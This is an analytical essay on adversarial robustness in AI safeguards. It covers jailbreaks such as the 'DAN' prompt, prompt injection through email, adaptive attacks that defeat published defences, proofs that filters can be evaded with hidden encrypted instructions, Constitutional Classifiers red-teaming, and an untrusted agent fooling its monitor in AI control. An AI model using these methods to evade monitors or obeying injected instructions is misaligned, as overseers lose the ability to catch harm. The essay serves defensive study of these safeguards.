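# Adversarial robustness as a shared limit on misuse safeguards and AI control

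## What adversarial robustness is and which safeguards depend on it

Adversarial robustness is how well a machine-learning model keeps behaving as intended on inputs chosen to make it fail. The idea comes from research on spam filters and image recognition. It matters for AI safety because several of the main safeguards for advanced AI rely on a trained model to judge text that an adversary wrote or shaped. A chatbot has to recognise a dangerous request however a user words it, and a model that checks another model's work has to recognise sabotage that looks like routine work. Such a safeguard can score very well in ordinary testing and still fail against the people or systems it is meant to stop.

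### Worst-case and average-case error

Developers usually test a model on inputs drawn at random from the kind of data it will receive. The share it gets wrong is its average-case error. Suppose a chatbot's filter errs on 1 in 1,000 ordinary inputs. Attackers can reword a forbidden request until one version gets through, then keep using that version. The filter may then err on every input they send, even though its average-case error has not changed.

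An attacker could eventually get past the filter even by rewording a request at random. If each new wording had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of slipping through, the attacker would have about a 63% chance of at least one success after 1,000 tries, and better than 99% after 5,000. Attackers who learn from each refusal need fewer tries. This calculation leaves out the operator's responses, such as closing an account that sends thousands of near-identical requests, and much of the disagreement about misuse is over how much those responses matter.

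More formally, take a classifier $f$, an input $x$ whose correct label is $y$, and a set $A(x)$ of the versions of $x$ that an attacker may submit, including $x$ itself. With probabilities taken over ordinary inputs, the two measures are:

- average-case error: $\Pr[f(x) \neq y]$
- worst-case error: $\Pr[\text{there is some } x' \in A(x) \text{ with } f(x') \neq y]$

For images, researchers usually let $A(x)$ be every picture close enough to the original that a person would not notice the change. Text has no such natural boundary. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, names two complications: text comes in discrete units, and an altered version has to keep its meaning. The same forbidden request can be made in translation, within a fictional frame or over a conversation of twenty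 messages, and nobody has listed every form it can take.

The gap between the two measures can be very large. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) trained a small network to read handwritten digits, and it misread 1.64% of ordinary test images. They then searched for the smallest change to each image that would make the network misread it. An average change of 0.058, on a scale where each pixel runs from 0 to 1, reduced the network's accuracy on its training images to zero. The network failed because the search had found changes that would fool it. Random noise of 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors in the same network, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on 5% of images.

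### From altered images to jailbreaks

These attacks are older than modern neural networks. Vassilev and colleagues trace them to theoretical work from 1988 and studies of spam filters from 2004. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues, who coined the term "adversarial examples", and a second group independently found an efficient way to generate them by computer. Szegedy and colleagues also noticed that an image altered to fool one network often fooled another trained on different data. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attributed the vulnerability to how linearly these networks respond to small changes, and argued that this would also explain why the same altered image fools different networks.

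Researchers then proposed defences, but others broke most of them within months or a few years. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) tested nine defences from papers just accepted at a leading conference, and broke six completely and one partially. Researchers still study the image problem. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) introduces it with a picture of a panda that a network stops recognising after a change invisible to humans.

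Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests. Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, users were trading prompts that got around the refusals. One was "DAN", short for "Do Anything Now", which was meant to make ChatGPT ignore its rules (Kumari, in the newspaper guide *Explained*, November 2026). People wrote these early prompts by hand. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first reliable automated attack on such models. It used a program to find prompts using small public models. These prompts also worked on commercial chatbots, in up to 84% of attempts on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and in 2.1% on Anthropic's Claude.

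*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) reports that algorithms that use little compute break image defences far better than any person could, but skilled people still routinely beat algorithms at attacking language models. This makes language models hard to test, because when a standard attack program fails to break one, that is not strong evidence that the model is robust, and large contests between human attackers are expensive.

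### Kinds of attack

A jailbreak is a prompting method that bypasses a model's safeguards. Many jailbreaks produce only one bad answer. A universal jailbreak works on a whole class of forbidden requests, which worries developers more because serious harm usually takes many steps and many questions. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about two years of testing with the leading developers, Davies compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe that reliably elicits harmful and accurate information, and contrasts it with a one-off case in which a model produces something toxic.

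FAR.AI, a research organisation that compares the safeguards of different companies, calls a jailbreak universal in its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) if it succeeds in more than 75% of attempts in at least one field of misuse. This threshold is a convention. A jailbreak that works half the time would fall below it, but might still be good enough for an attacker who can try again.

Any such count also depends on how hard the testers looked. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's toolkit recombined the building blocks of known jailbreaks, ran several hundred thousand prompts, and found no universal jailbreak in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak that got the same model to help with cyberattacks. Both findings can be true because, as Athalye and colleagues had pointed out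 years earlier for images, an attacker needs only one way through, while a defender has to show that none exists.

Researchers put most weight on adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs or revises with knowledge of the particular defence. A defence can pass a test that replays a fixed list of old attack prompts simply because its designers had seen similar ones. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to 12 published defences, they got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original evaluations of most of these defences had found attack success rates near zero. Following a custom from cryptography, they assumed that the attacker knows the design and has plenty of computing power. Their stated aim was to learn whether a defence could be broken at all, regardless of the effort required, so someone who cares mainly about that effort can accept their result and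 still draw a more hopeful conclusion.

In a prompt injection, an outsider works against the user by hiding instructions in something the model reads during a task, whereas in a jailbreak the user works against the wishes of the model's developer. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise the morning's email, and one message might tell the assistant to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Vassilev and colleagues attribute the weakness to the way applications combine trusted instructions and untrusted material in a single prompt.

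### Models that refuse and classifiers that block

A developer can stop a dangerous answer in two places. The first is inside the model, where refusal training teaches it to decline certain requests. The same model then has to both follow instructions and judge which ones to decline, and Kumari describes jailbreaks as exploiting the tension between those aims. Role-play requests are a common example, because playing along is usually helpful.

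A safety classifier is a separate model, or a small detector attached to the main model's internal signals, whose only task is to flag or block content. It has no other objective to balance against caution, so a persuasive cover story does not work on it in quite the same way. Its developer can also replace it or shift its threshold without retraining the main model. In July 2026, Anthropic described using cybersecurity classifiers for its Claude Fable 5 model alongside the model's own safety training, access limits, and monitoring after the fact.

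Shifting the threshold to block more requests also produces more false positives, harmless requests that the classifier blocks. Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the band of requests that are probably fine but that the classifier blocks anyway, and it made this band wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. As a result, the classifier may block a programmer who wants help fixing a known flaw. A wider margin catches more of the requests near the threshold. It is less clear that it catches an input that an attacker has searched for, because the classifier is itself a trained model and can be confidently wrong about such an input.

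An attacker who faces both kinds of safeguard has a harder job, because the same text must get past the classifier and still get a useful answer from the main model.

### Four places where robustness matters

The most familiar safeguard that depends on adversarial robustness is refusing dangerous requests. For example, a user who asks a chatbot to write ransomware and is refused may ask again, claiming it is for a training exercise. The user is the adversary, and controls the wording of the prompt, the number of attempts and, with some effort, the number of accounts. Users of a closed model cannot alter the model or its classifiers, and they learn about the defence mostly from the responses they receive.

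AI control means measures meant to keep a model from causing serious harm even if it is trying to. For example, a coding agent might work overnight on a bank's payment software while a second model, the monitor, reads every change and flags any that look dangerous. Because the bank cannot rule out that the agent is working against it, the agent is an untrusted model and the possible adversary. The agent writes nearly everything the monitor reads, including the comments in the code and often a record of its own reasoning. It could address a comment to the monitor, which would be a prompt injection from one model to another. But the agent normally gets little practice at evading the monitor. Unlike a user trying to get past a misuse safeguard, who can fail 500 times and come back the next day, the agent may lose its access after being caught once, so it has to guess beforehand what the monitor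 will miss.

An AI overseer grades another model's work. For example, a company might have one model draft replies to customers and a second model grade them, then train the first to write replies that earn high grades. If the grader overrates long or confident replies, the first model will learn to write them, even if nobody intends this. The adversary here is the training process, which can change every word of a reply, receives a score each time, and makes far more attempts than a human attacker could. A deliberate attack can work the same way. One of the methods in Nasr and colleagues' tests trains a language model to propose attack prompts, scores each prompt, and updates the model on the scores.

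When a developer releases a model's weights, the parameters set by training, anyone with a copy can run the model on their own computer, with no company in between. Someone who wants to misuse the model can also alter it, and Vassilev and colleagues list further training that removes refusals as a type of attack. A separate classifier gives even less protection than trained refusals, since the user need not run it. Robustness against clever prompts therefore does little to prevent misuse of an open-weight model. Open-weight models can also make the robustness of closed models less useful. Jailbreaking a closed model may take months of work, but that matters much less if an open-weight model can give the same help.

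In all four cases, a person or process searches for inputs or alterations that make a safeguard fail. The cases differ in how many attempts the adversary gets, what it learns from each, and whether it can reach the safeguard directly, so it is an open question whether they are all the same problem. If they are, a training method that made chatbots hard to jailbreak should also strengthen monitors and graders, and every new universal jailbreak is evidence of weakness in all of them. If the differences matter more, a run of successful jailbreaks would be weak evidence about whether a monitor can catch an untrusted model.

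There are three positions on this question. One is that the weakness is shared and lasting, so any safeguard that relies on a trained model to judge hostile text will fail against an attacker who adapts to it. Another is that perfect robustness is unnecessary, because layers of imperfect classifiers are already making attacks on the best-defended models slow and expensive. The third is only about misuse, and is that developers can contain it even if their models are not robust at all, by checking identities, monitoring accounts and limiting who can reach the dangerous capabilities.

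## The case that one weakness limits every safeguard

The argument that these safeguards share a weakness has four steps:

1. Misuse filters, monitors and AI overseers all rely on a trained model to judge whether a text or an action is acceptable.
2. An adversary writes the text or chooses the action, or at least influences it.
3. Trained models make mistakes on inputs that someone has searched for, however well they do on ordinary ones.
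4. So, for each of these safeguards, some adversary can defeat it.

People who hold this position usually also expect adversaries to defeat the safeguards in practice. That prediction does not follow from the four steps and needs its own evidence.

In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, Gleave and McLean (2023) distinguish the main system, which acts in the world, from the helper systems that developers use to train or check it, such as a model that grades its answers or a monitor that reads its code. They argue that most plans for aligning AI will fail if the main system exploits its helpers, and they expect the helpers to be exploitable. They worry less about outsiders fooling a main system that is already aligned, since a capable aligned system might be able to repair itself.

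The same reasoning applies to misuse if hostile users can access the best closed models and those models are more dangerous than open-weight ones. A developer would then want a model that refuses to help make a weapon however the user asks, but no developer has shown that it can train one.

In AI control, the monitor may be a weaker model, chosen because the company trusts it, and the stronger model could trick it into approving a harmful action. A monitor that is harder to fool would directly reduce this risk. This claim is narrower than Gleave and McLean's because it concerns only actions where a single miss could do lasting damage. If a grader gives slightly inflated marks every day, people have time to notice and correct it. Someone can therefore accept the argument for monitors and still doubt that robustness matters much for everyday grading.

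### Safeguards without a trained judge

Some safeguards don't depend on a trained judge. In a "plan-then-execute" design, an AI agent decides what steps to take before it reads any outside material, so an instruction hidden in an email cannot add a step. Nasr and colleagues left these designs out of their tests because their attacks could not have worked in most of the scenarios. However, the design makes agents less useful. An agent can plan ahead to summarise this morning's email, but not to do whatever the emails ask for.

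*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) describes an even stricter option for chatbots, in which the provider allows only inputs and outputs from a pre-approved list. The provider could in principle check every combination, though there might be far too many to check in practice. The chatbot would also become little more than a large lookup table.

Gleave and McLean recommend a middle course they call fault-tolerant alignment. Developers would give each model as few privileges as possible, stop the main system from querying its helpers where they can, and use several different kinds of check, so that at least one is likely to detect a problem. They were more hopeful about this than about making models robust, because many researchers had already worked on robustness and made only modest progress. But they warn that an input that fools one model often fools others, so three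 similar monitors may be little better than one.

These alternatives limit what a model can do or how much harm its mistakes can do. The shared-weakness argument is about the models people most want to use, which take any request and do open-ended work. For those models, a person or a system has to judge what the text means.

### How much the adversary controls

An adversary's influence over the judge's input varies a lot. Gleave and McLean rated several alignment methods by the main system's ability and incentive to exploit its helper, though they call these ratings subjective. They rated the risk as high both for training a model on a learned grader's scores and for scalable oversight, a family of methods in which AI systems help people supervise work that is too hard to check unaided.

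They rated the risk as low to medium for imitation learning, where a model learns to copy examples, because such a model gains little by fooling anyone. They gave the same rating to tools that inspect a finished model. The model may be unable to predict which tests to expect, and it has at most indirect control over what a tool reads from its weights.

These tools can still come under some selection pressure. A company is unlikely to discard an expensive model because it failed one check. It will probably adjust the training and test again, and each round favours models that pass, whether or not the underlying problem has been fixed. Something similar happens when researchers repeatedly tune their systems against the same test set.

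### Evidence from images and Go

The claim that trained models fail on inputs found by search has the most evidence. Gleave and McLean cite DensePure, then one of the best defences for image recognition, which comes with a mathematical guarantee that small changes to a picture will not alter the answer. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, the guarantee held for 77.8% of images when the changes were very small, and for 54.6% when the permitted change was three times larger but still invisible to people. After nearly a decade of work on defences, guaranteed accuracy under the larger change was below the 62% that AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012, scored on unaltered images. The best network at the time of the essay scored 91% on unaltered images.

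To test the hope that these failures would disappear as systems became more capable, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. They expected it to be unusually hard to exploit, because a Go program is built to cope with a hostile opponent and because KataGo looks ahead through possible moves as well as relying on a neural network. They trained an opponent specifically to beat it, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and this opponent won 97% of its games against a superhuman version.

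Searching more positions gave KataGo only limited protection. One early attack stopped working once KataGo searched 32 positions, but a later one still won 76% of games when KataGo searched 10 million, far more than the 2,048 at which it is already strongly superhuman. The later attack also worked against two other Go programs, but won only about 3% of games without further training. A Go player on the research team learned the strategy and, after a few games of trial and error, could often beat one of those two programs.

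Gleave and McLean concluded that, as far as they knew, no machine-learning system doing a non-trivial task had ever withstood a well-resourced attack. Cryptographers also spent decades breaking one another's ciphers. The Data Encryption Standard, introduced in 1975, was broken in 1999, largely because its keys were short, but its successor from 2001 has survived intense scrutiny and experts still consider it secure in practice. Gleave and McLean leave open whether machine learning will make similar progress on robustness before transformative AI arrives, afterwards, or never. They would consider the problem solved if nobody could practically exploit the system to cause a catastrophe, a fairly low bar that a model could meet while still failing on many inputs.

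### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* tests the claim on language models. Its authors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the 12 defences they attacked fall into four groups:

- Prompting defences add instructions to the model's prompt. Spotlighting marks the trusted text, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, and RPO adds a prompt that a program has tuned to prevent jailbreaks.
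- Training defences teach the model from examples of attacks. These were Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign.
- Filters are separate models that flag suspicious text. These were Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.
- Secret-knowledge defences rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel checks whether a model can still repeat a hidden key after reading the suspect text. MELON runs an agent a second time on a harmless task and raises an alarm if it takes the same actions as before.

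MetaSecAlign's designers had reported that only 2% of attacks succeeded on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks in which an outsider tries to hijack an AI agent. Data Sentinel's designers had tested it against some adaptive attacks of their own and reported that it missed almost none. The title of MELON's paper includes the words "provable defense".

Nasr and colleagues chose the method they thought most likely to work against each defence. For AgentDojo, they mainly used an automated search. One language model proposed attacks, another scored them from 1 to 10, and the search built on the best ones for up to 800 attempts. The table compares this search with a fixed attack supplied with the benchmark. The last column shows how many ordinary tasks the agent completed with each defence in place.

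| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
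| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The other five defences did no better. The search succeeded 96% of the time against MetaSecAlign. Attacks that a language model learned by trial and error succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, 100% against Circuit Breakers, and in every case tested against StruQ. Against Data Sentinel, the attacker made the model do a different task instead of its assigned one with more than 80% accuracy, which is about as high as it would be without a defence.

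Keeping the design secret gave MELON only limited protection. On Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, the search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker did not know how the defence worked, and 95% of the time when the attacker knew the published design.

The results for GPT-5 Mini show why the original tests were misleading. The fixed attack never succeeded against it, even with no defence, but the adaptive search succeeded 75% of the time. A researcher who ran only the fixed attack would have called the undefended model perfectly secure. Other researchers had run general-purpose attack programs, but with small budgets and without adapting them to the defence.

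Automated scoring can also make a defence look weaker than it is. In one experiment, the attacking model learned to repeat a target phrase many times, which earned a high score without showing a weakness in the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked their successful attacks by hand.

They also held a contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants beat every challenge, with 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON. People and the automated search attempted 29 of the same combinations of task, model and defence. At least one person succeeded on every combination, while the search succeeded on 69% of them. Among the people who tried all 29, the best succeeded on 75%.

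Most submissions still failed. Against MELON, the success rate per submission ranged from 0.0% to 2.4%, depending on the model. For GPT-5 on the Protect AI challenge, it was 0.0% with or without the filter, so any successes there were too rare to register. These rates probably understate what a skilled attacker could do, because the contest was open to beginners and to people who repeated the same submission. They do show that a defense can stop most attempts even when somebody gets through.

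One objection is that most of these defences took few resources and had been tested by their own designers. The three filters with published designs are small language models of an older type, and two of the four filters cut the number of ordinary tasks completed by nearly half. The 12 defences did not include Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a much more resource-intensive effort to block jailbreaks. Nasr and colleagues report that combining several filters did not stop their attacks either, but the filters they combined were similarly modest.

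I think their own results also support the reply. With no added defence, the search typically needed 58 attempts to find its first success against GPT-5 Mini and 13 against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it failed more often against GPT-5 Mini. Nasr and colleagues believe that a bigger budget would raise the success rate on GPT-5 Mini too, though they did not test this. The evaluation is strong evidence against trusting defences that have only faced fixed attacks, but weaker evidence about a defence that a large company keeps testing and repairing.

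### What the proofs about filtering establish

Experiments can only show that particular defences failed. Two groups of researchers have tried to prove that some kinds of filter must fail.

Glukhov and colleagues start from Rice's theorem, a classic result in computer science. The theorem states that no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. A filter that reads code and judges whether it will behave harmfully faces this problem. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem strictly applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory, but they point out that detecting malicious software is hard on real machines too.

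Their second result does apply to texts of limited length. Suppose a filter sees only a model's output and has to block anything with a forbidden meaning, including forbidden text in a code that the user can read. Suppose also that the model can apply any code the user describes. For any permitted text, there is some code that turns a forbidden text into it. The filter does not know which codes the user knows, so it can never safely let that text through. If $P$ is the set of permitted outputs and $\Sigma^n$ is the set of all texts up to length $n$, the only consistent choices are

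$$P = \emptyset \quad \text{or} \quad P = \Sigma^n$$

The filter must block everything or nothing.

This result depends on a very generous assumption about what the user might know. A code that turns a weather report into weapon instructions could itself contain the instructions, in which case the user already has them. Glukhov and colleagues accept that real attackers must choose a code before they know the answer. The result also does not cover a filter that reads the prompt and the output together, because the prompt may reveal the code.

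Glukhov and colleagues also describe how a user could assemble something harmful from harmless parts. Ransomware, for example, consists of functions that each have ordinary uses, and a user could request them in separate conversations. Even a classifier that assessed each answer perfectly would approve them all. The user has to know how the parts fit together, which limits how much the model has helped. Better classifiers would not solve this problem, and Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating it as a computer security problem, with access controls and monitoring of users. Their paper therefore supports efforts to contain misuse without robust models at least as much as it supports pessimism.

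Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, use cryptography to study filters, above all those that are cheaper to run than the model they protect. Developers generally want such filters, since running a second model of the same size on every request would be expensive. Their main proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a problem that is quick to set but slow to solve. One version asks for

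$$r^{2^t} \bmod n, \qquad n = pq$$

where $p$ and $q$ are large prime numbers. Whoever set the puzzle knows $p$ and $q$ and can use them as a shortcut. Cryptographers believe that everyone else has to square the number $t$ times in a row, and that extra computers do not speed this up. The setter can choose $t$ so that the main model has time to solve the puzzle and the filter does not.

In the proof, the attacker then hides a harmful instruction behind such a puzzle, inside a prompt that looks innocent. A language model makes many random choices as it writes, and well-encrypted text looks random, so the attacker can replace those choices with the encrypted instruction and still get a prompt that looks like the model's ordinary writing. No filter that runs much faster than the main model can distinguish this prompt from an innocent one. The main model solves the puzzle, recovers the instruction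 and follows it.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, that innocent prompts are varied enough to hide something in, and that the main model is built to look for hidden instructions and carry them out. Ball and colleagues admit that the last assumption is contrived, but argue that weaknesses that looked artificial have led to real losses before. Their example is a 2016 attack on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, in which thieves took more than $60 million using a flaw that people had considered theoretical. The attack is a good reason to take theoretical flaws seriously, but it does not show that existing chatbots have this one.

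Ball and colleagues also prove that, for any model, there could be a second model whose outputs are harmful but look the same as the first model's to every efficient output filter, even one with more computing time than the model. "Harmful" here means harmful by a standard that neither the model nor the filter can check, so the damage may appear only when someone acts on the output. They note that output filters are easy to build where harm is easy to recognise. The theorem therefore has little bearing on explicit weapon instructions. It is more relevant to an untrusted model that writes a business plan or a large piece of software with a subtle flaw.

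From these results they conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, and that a system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment. They apply this to a proposal to use a trustworthy AI as a guardrail for a more powerful one. They argue that a weaker guardrail will miss some harmful prompts, and they question why anyone would use the untrusted system if the guardrail is just as capable. One possible reason is that developers may want a second opinion, since two equally capable models may fail in different places.

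Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) said the mathematics shows that filtered systems "can never be completely safe". That is a fair summary if "completely" means guaranteed against every possible attack. The proofs do not rule out classifiers that read a model's internal signals. The main proof also does not rule out prompt filters that use as much compute as the model itself, but the theorem on output filters holds however much compute the filter uses. Two further theorems show that even prompt filters with that much compute can be defeated if the model shares a secret key with the attacker or has a public key that the attacker can use. The proofs also do not estimate how much effort it would take to break a real product. In Ball and colleagues' main proof, the attacker's prompts take little compute to produce, but they work only on the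 specially built model. Finding an attack that works on any other model could take minutes or years.

### From possible attacks to successful ones

Whether an attacker succeeds depends on what happens after a failed attempt. Suppose each attempt has a chance $q$ of working, and each failure has a chance $c$ of getting the attacker permanently shut out. If attempts are independent, the chance of succeeding before being shut out is

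$$\frac{q}{q + (1-q)c}$$

With the judge's fallibility held constant at $q$ = 1%, an attacker who keeps trying and is never banned is certain to succeed eventually. If 10% of failed attempts lead to a ban, the chance of ever succeeding drops to about 9%, and if half of them do, it drops to about 2%.

Nasr and colleagues' tests are close to the case with no bans. Their search could fail hundreds of times without consequences, and when it attacked a filter, it received the filter's confidence score after each attempt. These conditions are sensible for testing whether a defence has a weakness, but they are much easier for the attacker than those set by a service that closes accounts and reveals little, or by a company that may withdraw an untrusted model after catching it once.

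Defenders of the shared-weakness argument can reasonably reply that attackers can practise on other models, because attacks developed on one model often work on another, as Zou and colleagues showed with commercial chatbots. There may also be many attackers. If ten work independently and each has a 9% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 61%. An attacker who finds a universal jailbreak can also share it with the rest.

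Their most important answer is that the ban itself usually depends on another trained model to decide which failures look suspicious, because a service with millions of users cannot have people read every conversation. An attacker who can fool the filter, which raises $q$, may be able to fool that model too, which would lower $c$. But the second model's task is easier. It can use an account's whole history and does not have to answer immediately, and the attacker may never learn what it flagged. It could miss most individual attempts and still catch someone who needs hundreds of them.

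## The case that layered classifiers are making attacks expensive

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) concedes that it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks, but claims that classifiers make successful jailbreaks "very costly and high-effort to produce". If jailbreaks are hard enough to produce, most people who want to misuse a model will give up or fail, and the developer will have time to find and fix the remaining weaknesses.

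The argument works best for harms that take many steps, so *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) concentrates on universal jailbreaks and accepts that an occasional harmful answer will get through. Its threat model is someone without scientific training who wants to make a chemical or biological weapon. This person cannot check the model's answers and so needs them to be reliable as well as detailed.

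A simple calculation shows how much the number of steps could matter. Suppose an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, and the steps are independent. The chance of getting detailed answers at all $N$ steps is

$$0.6^N$$

which is about 0.6% for ten steps and 0.004% for twenty. Sharma and colleagues use a similar model, in which the attacker gets partial information the rest of the time, and conclude that their safeguards could cut the help a model gives by several orders of magnitude. They call the model illustrative. Its weak point is the assumption of independence, since a wording that works on one question will often work on the next. A universal jailbreak is the extreme case, so the calculation is only reassuring while nobody has one.

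### How Constitutional Classifiers work

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic published their method in January 2025. It starts with a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary English that lists what a classifier should block and allow. For chemical weapons, the blocked list includes buying and purifying restricted chemicals, and the allowed list includes high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals. The allowed list helps the classifier learn not to block everything that mentions chemistry.

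A language model without refusal training then writes requests and answers for every category on both lists. The researchers translate and paraphrase these examples, rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and prompt a model to invent new attacks. All of this becomes training data. If a new kind of attack or a new danger appears, they can change the rules and generate new data without waiting for examples of real misuse.

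They use this data to train two language models as classifiers. The input classifier checks the user's prompt for dangerous requests. It also learns to block prompts that set up a code or otherwise make the answer unreadable on its own, since such an answer could get past the other classifier.

The output classifier reads the answer while the main model is still writing it. Chatbots show their answers a few words at a time, so a classifier that waited for the end would either delay every reply or let harmful text reach the user first. This one makes a new prediction after each token, a word or piece of a word. If $t_{1:k}$ is the first $k$ tokens of the answer, and $y = 1$ means that the whole answer will turn out to be harmful, the classifier estimates

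$$p(y = 1 \mid t_{1:k})$$

and the system stops the answer as soon as the estimate passes a threshold. A single high estimate anywhere is enough to end the reply. Sharma and colleagues therefore wanted to train the classifier on its highest estimate so far, but this made training unstable, so they began with the separate estimates and shifted gradually to the highest one.

### The first red-teaming results

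Sharma and colleagues paid outsiders to attack a prototype over two months. They invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively took part. Participants knew the system's general design and tried to get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The reward rose with the number of questions answered, up to $15,000. The researchers estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), but warn that this may be too high because it relies partly on self-reports.

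Nobody found a universal jailbreak. An automated grader compared each answer with answers from a model without safeguards, and none of the 113 reports reached half of that model's detail on all ten questions. Nine reports reached that level on more than six. When the grader required detail similar to that model's, no report met the standard on more than five questions, and the most successful participant met it on six across all of their reports. Many of the best-scoring answers exploited the grading, for example by gaining points through sheer length.

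One report did seem to contain answers to every question, but it relied on a programming error that let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues did not count this as a failure of the classifier, but a real attacker could have exploited the same error.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which would make it unusable as a product. The researchers then built a version with smaller classifiers, a longer list of allowed topics and new thresholds. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, this version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The new version added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In an automated test on chemical weapons, jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against the model alone and 4.4% of the time with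 the classifiers.

The automated test included kinds of attack that the researchers had kept out of the training data, and some they had designed to get past classifiers. But the set of attacks was fixed, and Nasr and colleagues later showed that such a test reveals little about how a defense will hold up against an attacker who adapts. Larger classifiers trained on more data were harder to get past. This result calls for the same caution, but it does suggest that the small filters in Nasr and colleagues' study may be a poor guide to what a well-funded developer can build.

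In February 2025, Anthropic opened a week-long public demonstration that let people adapt their attacks. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did after that. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline.

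The demonstration showed that the classifiers can be defeated. Anthropic replies that the contest was easier than real misuse. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker without expertise would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal service, it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered them, and retrain the classifiers once it understood the attack. Both points are fair, though the grader matters less for an attacker who knows enough chemistry to recognise a good answer.

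### Reading the answer with its prompt

Further testing exposed two weaknesses. In some attacks, the user scattered a request across harmless-looking material and had the main model reassemble it. In others, the main model disguised its answer so that it looked harmless to a classifier that had not seen the prompt. Both exploit the use of separate classifiers for prompts and answers. Glukhov and colleagues' proof about disguised answers does not rule out the obvious remedy, which is to let one classifier see both.

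Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) made that change in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Their "exchange classifier" reads the prompt, then continuously evaluates the answer alongside it as the main model writes. A substitute word that looks innocent in the answer may be obviously suspicious next to the prompt that introduced it.

Paid red teams tested the old and new designs, this time with eight questions. In the old system, participants found four jailbreaks that got the model to answer all eight with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. These took an average of 27 hours each, by the participants' own count. In the new system they found one, which took 100 hours. The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the two classifiers it replaced.

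Cunningham and colleagues also measured how much these attacks reduce the quality of the model's answers. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Two of the attacks lowered its score to 49% and 32.3%. An attacker who gets through may therefore be getting help from an effectively weaker model. Defenders cannot rely on this, because the loss varied so much between attacks. *AI Security Leaderboard* also cites newer research in which the loss disappears as models become more capable.

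### A cheap check before an expensive one

To reduce the compute needed, Cunningham and colleagues arranged their classifiers in a cascade. A classifier that uses little compute checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate, compute-intensive classifier, which decides whether to block them.

If the cheap check costs $c_1$ per request, the expensive check costs $c_2$, and the cheap check passes on a share $p$ of traffic, the average cost per request is

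$$c_1 + p\,c_2$$

Suppose the first check uses 1 unit of compute per request, the second classifier uses 10, and 5% of traffic goes on to the second. The average is 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.5 units, compared with 10 if the second classifier read everything. The first check accounts for two-thirds of the 1.5 units, so reducing its compute further is the obvious next step.

A cascade also reduces false positives. When the first classifier flags a harmless request, the user normally notices nothing, because the flag only sends the request to a second, more thorough classifier. If the first classifier flags 5% of traffic and the second blocks 1 in 100 of those requests, users see refusals on only 0.05% of traffic.

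The drawback of a cascade is that an attack succeeds if it escapes either classifier. If the cheap one flags 98% of attacks and the expensive one blocks 95% of those it sees, the cascade stops about 93%, slightly fewer than the expensive classifier would stop alone. So a cascade mainly saves money. Defence in depth, where an attacker has to get past every layer, requires combining the cascade with other safeguards, such as the main model's own refusals.

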